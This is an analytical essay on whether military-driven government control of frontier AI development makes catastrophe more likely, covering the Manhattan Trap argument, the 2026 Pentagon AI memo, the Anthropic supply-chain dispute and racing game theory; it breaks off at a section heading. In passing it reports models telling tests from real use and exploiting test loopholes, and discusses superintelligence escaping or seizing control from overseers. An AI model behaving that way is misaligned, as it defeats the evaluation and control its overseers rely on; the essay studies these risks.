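# Militarised Government Involvement in Advanced AI Development as a Route to Catastrophe

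## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Most leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from private companies. Some researchers expect governments, especially those of the United States and China, to become more involved in building them for military reasons, and argue that this would make a catastrophe more likely. They think a state that treats AI as a weapon it must have before a rival does will deploy systems too early and skip tests and independent checks that might have caught their faults. Other researchers argue that a government project could be safer than companies racing one another.

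The argument is a chain of six steps:

1. A state comes to see advanced AI as decisive for military power.
2. It takes over the direction of AI development, in whole or in part.
3. Urgency and secrecy follow, because officials fear that a rival will get there first or steal the work.
4. Safety margins shrink.
5. The state deploys a system that fails badly or escapes human control.
6. The harm is too large to reverse.

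Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, supply most of these steps. They argue that a state racing for a decisive AI system would have to work quickly and in secret, and would feel pressure to build it before anyone had adequate means of controlling it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that anyone who believes such a system could overpower a superpower's armed forces must also believe that losing control of it would endanger the state that built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut their precautions one after another to keep up.

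Any of the six steps may fail to happen. Officials may go on treating AI as one important technology among many, which Katzke and Futerman judged in late 2024 was still the dominant view in US politics. A state may direct the work and keep its safety rules. A rushed system may still work. Even if each step is probable, the full chain can be much less so. If each step had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the full chain would have a chance of about 26%. The claim is also comparative, because companies can cut corners and lose control of their systems without military involvement. It therefore depends on how much military direction by a state would raise or lower the risk that exists without it.

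### The systems and their risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report classes AGI as hypothetical, though Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think it already exists.

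Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and field mice. It could also develop quickly, because AI that is good at AI research can help build a better successor, which can then do the same. Researchers call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the work that AI coding agents already do for AI engineers may be an early stage of it.

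The military interest in advanced AI comes from the idea of a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower every rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that to provide one, a new system must increase military capability very rapidly, since rivals could match a gradual increase. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. They focus on superintelligence because AGI might not meet these conditions. A country could gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it first.

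Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Unwatched behaviour is hard to check. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Alignment also depends on whose intentions are meant. A system that faithfully carries out a reckless order is aligned with whoever gave it, but Bengio and colleagues point out that "human intentions" can mean those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole.

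Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, but usage varies. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, treats loss of control as a matter of degree and counts even a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions. Older writing on AI safety treated it as a threshold. Only severe cases would complete the chain from militarised development to catastrophe, because a company can withdraw a misbehaving chatbot. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that losing control of AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, which may rule out the usual engineering method of trial and error.

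A safety margin is the reserve of time, testing, design tolerance and independent review that lies between normal operation and disaster. A passenger lift, for example, has steel ropes that can bear several times the weight of a full car, a separate brake that grips the rails if the car drops too fast, and an outside inspector who checks both. On an ordinary day the lift would run just as well without the extra rope strength, the brake or the inspection. An owner in a hurry could remove half the ropes and cancel the inspection, and people might ride for years before anything happened. So if a programme cuts its safety margins and has no accident, that does not show the cuts were safe.

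In AI, much of the margin is warning time. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project keep a wide buffer between the capabilities its engineers must report and those that would force it to halt, so that leaders hear of a danger well before they reach it. The frequency of testing also matters, because a model can change more between checks when they are further apart. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic's figure was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. But AI developers have no way to work out how much margin they have left that compares with how lift engineers calculate the load on a rope.

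### How far a state can be involved

Cheng and Katzke (2024) argue in *Soft Nationalization* that a state takeover of AI in the United States is more likely to be gradual than a single act, such as the seizure of a company. They use "total nationalisation" for full public ownership and control, and "soft nationalisation" for measures by which a government can steer a private industry without owning it. They list thirteen sets of such measures, which fall roughly into five roles. The precedents below are theirs.

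| The government's role | What it does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Pays a company to build models for military or official use | Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, which designs secret aircraft |
| Adviser | Stations liaison officers in the company or places advisers beside its leaders | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Gatekeeper | Approves or refuses training runs, releases and customers | Licensing of new medicines |
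| Director | Takes board seats, appoints executives or runs the company through a joint committee | The mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Owner | Buys a majority stake or the whole company | General Motors in 2009; the railway Conrail in 1976 |

A government can hold several of these roles at once, and it can exercise extensive control without ownership. In one of the hypothetical scenarios Cheng and Katzke use to illustrate their model, US intelligence learns in 2029 of a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The US government responds by making AI companies devote substantial resources to military work, requiring security clearances for key researchers, restricting what they may share abroad, and placing its own representatives on company boards. The companies remain privately owned under these measures. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize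 AI Labs?* also separates ownership from authority. Its scale runs from visibility (the state must know what a company is training) through conditional permission and operational integration to seizure. It prefers the term "state steering" for China, because the Chinese government can already shape what companies do through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

Cheng and Katzke think total nationalisation is unlikely in the United States because several of the companies involved are worth more than a trillion dollars, a takeover would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and officials believe private competition produced the American lead. They also say lesser measures would probably be enough for national security. These are good reasons in ordinary politics, but they would matter less to a government convinced, as the claim assumes, that superintelligence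 was about to determine the balance of power.

The far end of the scale is a national project, a single government-directed effort to build AGI or superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three forms this could take in the United States: the government could nationalise the existing companies, set up its own project, or partner with private developers. To succeed, such a project would probably also have to stop anyone else from building the same thing. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. A project that used the Act to claim most of the available computing power would in effect ban large training runs elsewhere, without formal nationalisation. Lawyers dispute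 whether the Act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

### State and military are different things

None of these roles is military in itself. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, evaluates models from the leading companies without a military aim. AI development can also take on a military character without state ownership, when a company shapes its products and timetable to win defence contracts. People outside government use martial language too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, took out the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It was addressed to the new president and read "America Must Win the AI War."

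Militarised state involvement means government direction of AI development in which the pursuit of military advantage determines its aims, pace and secrecy. A defence ministry that buys a commercial model to translate documents does not qualify, because the company still decides what to build next and when it is ready. A civilian energy ministry that ran a secret crash programme to beat a rival to superintelligence would qualify, even if it employed no soldiers. The distinction affects safety because a civilian evaluator's job is to find reasons to delay a model, whereas The Cairo Review argues that a military that has come to depend on a model will demand assured access to it and the right to override the company's objections.

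### Where the debate came from

Much of the present debate goes back to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays online. One of them, *Situational Awareness: IV. The Project*, forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In this account, opinion in Washington changes after a frightening demonstration of AI's powers or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. The leading companies then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner did not expect literal nationalisation. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so his forecast is closer to Cheng and Katzke's than their criticism of it suggests. He presented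 the main claim as a prediction, but also defended such a project, partly because he thought a lead over rivals could allow time for safety work.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended the idea to Congress. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how economic relations with China affect national security. It can advise Congress but cannot bind it. All twelve commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which went to Congress on 19 November 2024. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Specifically, the Commission said Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies,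 and the secretary of defense should give the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", which moves a project's orders to the front of the queue at its suppliers. Both measures would help the programme move faster and grow larger, and the recommendation sets no safety conditions.

The goal was also loosely worded. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part matches how most researchers use the term, but the second comes close to describing superintelligence, which would be much harder to control.

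The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, replied the next day. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, its president, Tegmark (2024), wrote, "An AGI race is a suicide race." Tegmark argued that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve and copy itself very quickly. Tegmark added that nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, and that a race would leave no time to find out. Tegmark wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that strengthen industry, medicine, science and defence and stay under human control.

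In his reply, Tegmark treats loss of control as the almost inevitable result of a race, while Katzke and Futerman, writing later, leave its probability open. Aschenbrenner also feared that a superintelligence would try to seize control from its overseers, and was "not confident" that a government project would handle the danger competently. They disagree about whether a state that is rushing could control such a system at all, and whether anyone else would do better.

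## How far have governments gone in bringing frontier AI under military direction?

The main statement of American military policy on frontier AI is a memo sent on 9 January 2026 to the senior leaders of the Department of War (2026), which called itself the Department of Defense until late 2025. In it, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tells the armed forces to become "AI-first" and describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. Most of the memo is about how fast the military should adopt models that private companies have already built.

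### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and six months to give a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) to help run battles, including the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial chatbots. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must report every month on how quickly the projects deploy their systems, and must rank a wider group of AI efforts by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Hegseth did not order a similar count of errors or near misses, though a serious failure would presumably show up in the figures for mission impact.

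The same office must arrange for the military to have AI companies' newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion in deciding which models to buy. The deadline could make the military's AI safer, because newer models are often more robust, as Hegseth points out, and a force that runs an old model keeps its faults. But the department has to fit security checks, integration with military software and any testing of its own into those 30 days.

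Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" bears directly on the fear that a state in a race would accept unsafe AI, but he did not say what he meant by alignment. An AI researcher would take him to mean that the department should field systems that may not do what their users intend, because delay is worse. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "align" for agreement between policies, as when he tells officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his directives. If he meant that here too, he was telling them not to wait until every office and rulebook agreed. The neighbouring sentences, on adoption rates and deployment speed, fit either meaning. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the trade-off as being about the AI systems themselves when it describes a later strategy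 in which the Department of the Navy repeats it.

"Alignment" probably has its technical meaning here, since by 2026 the term was standard among people who wrote about frontier models. How alarming that is depends on the system. An imperfectly aligned chatbot that summarises reports usually does little harm, and the department may well lose more by adopting it slowly. That is much less obvious for agents that help choose targets, but the memo applies the same rule to both.

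Hegseth also called for a "wartime approach to blockers". The memo tells officials to remove them in areas including data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Officials could read the testing item as an order to remove whatever slows testers down, such as a queue for equipment, or as an order to treat testing itself as a blocker. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, including the department's own testing rules.

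Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Suppliers could no longer use a contract to forbid a lawful use they thought dangerous, though they could still advise against it.

### What the strategy has changed

The military has taken up AI quickly, although its officials disagree on the numbers. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Decoder gives 1.5 million daily users for June 2026, up from 80,000 at launch. By early July the total was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million of them used it nearly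 every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). If Mazol was right, the June figure cannot have meant daily users in the ordinary sense. He also gave 80,000 as the number of people in the department who used any generative AI when Donald Trump's second term began, so the launch figure is doubtful too. In the same week, another senior official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in one week, which is larger than Mazol's total (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It seems safe to say that more than half of the department's staff have tried the platform and that far fewer depend on it.

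One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home matched four hours on government systems. Another official refuses to look at work that staff have not run through AI at least once. This requirement raises usage figures whether or not the tool helps, and under the memo those figures influence funding. Mazol said the department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

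It is harder to find out what has happened to testing. In the most detailed account, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) support removing old barriers but argue that the department has not built the means to judge what it now adopts. On 1 May it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity. If each vendor released four models a year, the department would have a new one to evaluate about every 11 days. It also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects. Kane and Chaudhry think hurried evaluation defeats its purpose, because when nobody has worked out how a model fails, soldiers learn to distrust it and work around it. They also fear that fluent answers with precise coordinates could persuade soldiers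 to trust a model too much.

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, in which he backed the 30-day deadline for getting new models to users. One of the memorandum's four pillars was assurance, which means making sure that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it.

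By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (reported in Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). That was only a month after the memo, so the vacancies are little evidence of its effect, but they show that the office had few people to take on the extra work.

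The arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is evidence on the other side. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected it in early July. It went live on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The department evidently still tests some products for much longer than 30 days before it lets staff use them. But security testing mainly checks whether secrets could leak or intruders could get in, and an unreliable model can pass it. The reports show that testers have more work and more pressure to finish it quickly, but none compares the department's tests before and after January, and they do not show that officials have dropped any particular test.

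### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic soon opposed the "any lawful use" policy. Its Claude was then the only frontier model on the military's most secret networks. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later appeals court opinion, lists these as "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 27 February. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), published before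 the deadline, explains the law. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Hegseth then formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", a label that officials more often apply to companies they suspect of ties to adversary governments, as Croxton noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Either this designation or the Defense Production Act would have ended the company's veto, but the two rest on opposite premises. A government invokes the Act because it cannot do without a product, and designates a supply-chain risk because it thinks the product is unsafe to keep.

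By early March US forces were also relying on Claude in combat. Kane and Chaudhry describe how Central Command used it, through Palantir's Maven targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Removing Claude took time. In September, roughly a week after the 180 days ran out, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models. He also said the department had been wrong to depend on a single model, whoever made it.

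Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, ruling two to one that the Pentagon had acted reasonably under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority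 took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

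Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while Hegseth argued that the military could not depend on a model with a supplier's limits built in when fighting a war. There is also a respectable democratic argument for the department's position, which is that law and elected officials should decide what the military may do, rather than a company's terms of service. The department said it objected to Anthropic having a veto, and the dispute does not show that it planned either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden.

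Even so, the episode weakened one independent check. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will have noticed. However, The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which soon agreed to run its models on the military's classified networks, cites similar red lines but relies on contractual and technical safeguards to enforce them. It is unknown whether those safeguards would hold in a serious disagreement with the department.

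### When the government slowed things down

In June 2026 the same government began to hold some models back. Under an executive order, AI companies can voluntarily give federal agencies access to a new model up to 30 days before release, so the agencies can test it against classified benchmarks. The order expressly rejects a licensing system. It was a compromise after the White House withdrew an earlier version in late May, and The Cairo Review takes the change as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

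Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by invoking export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. One was Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Both stayed unavailable until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and press reports traced the warning about this to Amazon's cloud business, according to The Cairo Review. The government published no evidence. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

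Both measures were partly cautious. A classified test before release can uncover a dangerous ability while there is still time to act on it, and could make the military's 30-day deadline safer. If government evaluators had a model for a month before release and the armed forces waited most of a month after release, the state would have nearly 60 days before fielding the model. However, the January memo does not make fielding depend on the results of the earlier tests.

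They also gave the state more control. The order makes agencies early users of models as well as early testers, and the withdrawal addressed what other people might do with a model, not the risk of it acting against its operators' wishes. In early June, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review. The department had spent three months removing Anthropic's products. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, concluded that Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly" on such abilities. The return of the models after 19 days counts against that, but Zhou was right that the government worried about who had access. Such worry does not ensure that a state will be careful about how its own forces use the technology.

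### China

In China the state had strong control over AI companies before frontier models existed. Companies must file and register their models and go through cybersecurity reviews. According to the Cairo Review, central state-owned enterprises also invest in computing centres and form consortia that draw private companies into national projects, and the current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services and to evaluate models. The state has a good reason not to take over the leading laboratories, because they depend on young engineers, open research networks and commercial customers, and could lose all three under bureaucratic management.

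The Chinese military is buying AI. According to The Decoder, Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of its public procurement requests and found trials of AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, target acquisition and deepfake propaganda. Narrow systems can do most of these jobs, and an army could want all of them without any interest in superintelligence. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military-industrial complex, whereas American laboratories supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies directly. This evidence is incomplete because China's military keeps much of its work secret, and the Georgetown researchers could study only the requests it published.

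Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on" racing to superintelligence. Its main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread the technology through industry, services, government and science, which suits a country that expects to gain more from using AI widely than from being first to build a decisive system. Beijing also encourages open-source collaboration. A state in a secret race would have little reason to let its companies publish models that rivals can copy, although companies could publish older models and withhold their best.

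The evidence that China might be racing to superintelligence is mostly about capacity. China is expanding its computing power and trying to end its dependence on foreign technology, which would help in a race but would also serve an ordinary industrial policy. It could also redirect its companies quickly and with little public notice. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider tougher measures if American or allied laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies with other incentives. On the public record, China is probably not racing to superintelligence now, but it could start in response to US actions.

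American leaders are more open about competition. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by warning against "unilateral disarmament". Neither man was necessarily talking about superintelligence.

### Where the two countries stand

The United States is mainly a customer on the scale from customer to owner, but it has punished a supplier for refusing its terms, and in June it also acted as a gatekeeper. Had Hegseth carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the government would have come close to directing a company's work. In June, Trump also showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, and the government already holds one in the chipmaker Intel. Private owners still decide what to train and when. Military aims therefore shape how the United States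 deploys frontier AI much more than how companies develop it, and the January memo contains no plan to build AGI or superintelligence.

The nearest thing to an American national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but puts it under the Department of Energy and directs it to speed up scientific research with AI, government data and federal supercomputers. Hegseth's memo mentions the mission once, promising that the military will support and use its computing platform. The mission does not take over the AI companies or stop them from building the same things.

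China's government has gone further as a gatekeeper and director of AI development, and its state-owned enterprises own some of the computing power its AI industry relies on. The leading laboratories are still largely privately owned, at least formally, and there is little public sign that the military sets their goals or timetables. Neither government has declared a national project to build AGI or superintelligence.

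## Why would a race lead a state to accept less safety?

A government that knows its AI could cause a disaster may still deliberately cut safety tests and deploy it, because it thinks a rival's victory would be about as bad and is more likely. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the most exact account of this reasoning and helps show which of its assumptions a government could get wrong.

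### The racing model

In the simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later researchers have extended, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each starts with a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

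A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know how capable each other is, and the leader has a head start of d. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than d below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, the follower can expect a payoff of slightly less than s − d from overtaking and (1 − e) × s from staying behind. So it has no reason to overtake as long as s − d ≤ (1 − e) × s, which rearranges to s ≤ d/e.

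The leader wants s to be as high as possible because s is also its chance of success. But at any level above d/e, the follower would gain by undercutting it. The leader therefore chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for a race in which everyone's capability is public. The leader always wins such a race, and the danger comes from the precautions it gives up to stay ahead.

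If enmity (e) is 1 and capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the model gives an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4, so that skill mattered much more than recklessness, the risk with two teams would be 23%. Nobody can measure a real AI programme's capability or caution on such scales, so these figures are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful: a larger lead makes the race safer, and more enmity makes it more dangerous.

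### What a national merger would change

Both quantities could change if a state took charge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a Chinese company has 0.5. The leading company is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival. If e is 0.5, its safety level is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If the US government merges the two American companies, the merged project's nearest rival is the Chinese one. Its lead doubles to 0.4, even if it is no more capable than the better company was. With e still at 0.5, safety would rise to 0.8. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a military one and e doubles to 1, safety is 0.4/1 = 0.4, the same as before the merger, and the chance of disaster is still 60%.

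The model alone is therefore not enough to determine whether state control helps. Supporters of a national project, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, emphasise the lead it could give a country, while critics emphasise the enmity it could create between countries. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers partly because joint projects build trust between the teams that join them, but a merger inside one country does not build trust between countries.

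How much a military takeover of AI development would raise enmity (e) depends on whether enmity comes from attitudes or from the technology itself. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower everyone else, a state that lost the race would suffer terribly whether soldiers or civilians had run the winning project, so e would be high either way. Militarisation adds to the danger when it leads officials to treat a less powerful technology as decisive, or gives a rival government a new reason to fear losing. The second effect seems plausible for China, whose main AI policy is still to spread the technology through the economy.

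Enmity could even exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, draw a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that similar thinking in a future AI race could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

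### Why a decisive prize is dangerous to win

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence provided a decisive military advantage, loss of control would be both more likely and more disastrous. Such an advantage depends on very rapid improvement, so control methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable successor, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones. A state would also want the system to pursue goals by itself, because much of its military value would come from acting without waiting for people. Engineers would then have to specify the right goals and make sure the system had learned them. Finally, a race would pull people and money away from research on control.

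Only that last point is about racing. A system that improved so fast would be hard to control even if one careful laboratory built it with no competitors. The argument shows that people who want to race for a decisive weapon ought to worry a great deal about controlling it, but not how much the race itself adds to the danger. Katzke and Futerman rely for that on the same competitive pressure that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

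Their argument against hoping for a comfortable lead is stronger. A rival that saw itself falling far behind might attack the project. It would be more likely to hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

### The choice between 10% and 20%

A government could accept all of this and still decide to build the system. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. The US government counts both as the worst possible outcome, so it builds the system because that carries the lower risk.

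The United States breaks even when its own chance of losing control equals the chance of a Chinese system. If the chance of a Chinese system is 20%, the United States builds unless its chance of losing control is above 20%. If its chance of losing control is 10%, it holds back once the chance of a Chinese system falls below 10%. Building therefore becomes more attractive as control methods improve and less attractive as China becomes less likely to build, for example because of a treaty that inspectors can check.

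The same decision is much worse for everyone else. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and would not build if the United States did. If the United States waits, the chance that anyone loses control is 2% (10% of the 20% chance that China builds). If the United States builds, the chance is 10%. Building therefore halves the US government's own risk of the worst outcome but makes a global disaster five times as likely.

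The calculation also assumes that Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control of a superintelligence (e = 1). With the other assumptions unchanged, the United States would do better to wait if it thought domination less than about 44% as bad. Some people would put the figure well above 44% and others well below it, so two officials who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether to build.

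### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

That example treats the chance that China builds as fixed, but it may depend on what China expects the United States to do. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. The numbers below are one state's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
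| State races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the state does better by holding back too, because 10 is more than 2. If the rival races, the state does better by racing, because 1 is more than 0. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore stable. (The paper's own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, that would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. The text says otherwise, so the payoffs above are the ones Katzke and Futerman evidently intended.)

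Changing the 2 in the table to 12 would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A promise not to race would then mean little, since each side would break it whenever it could.

A trust dilemma leaves more room for an agreement, even one that inspectors can't fully verify. With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, the state would need to be at least 33% confident. If it were worth 10 or more, no level of confidence would justify holding back.

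The dispute is therefore about how much a state would gain by winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would gain little, because it might provoke a war before it won, and after winning it might lose control of its system or keep control and find that a few people at home had gained unlimited power. An official who thought control was nearly solved and trusted those few people would value victory much more, and would face a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody could prove either view wrong before the system existed. A state also has to guess how much its rival values victory, because restraint is safe only if both see a trust dilemma.

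Checking an agreement may also be harder than *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) suggests. The paper argues that intelligence agencies could spot a superintelligence project by its huge data centres, its electricity use and the movements of its researchers. But companies already build enormous data centres for commercial AI, and a model that helps customers write software can also help engineers build its successor. Inspectors might see every building and still not know what the computers inside were for. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

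Some company leaders have described their position as a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A company risks little by making such statements until a rival offers to stop, and neither leader speaks for a government.

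### Does it help to know what a rival is doing?

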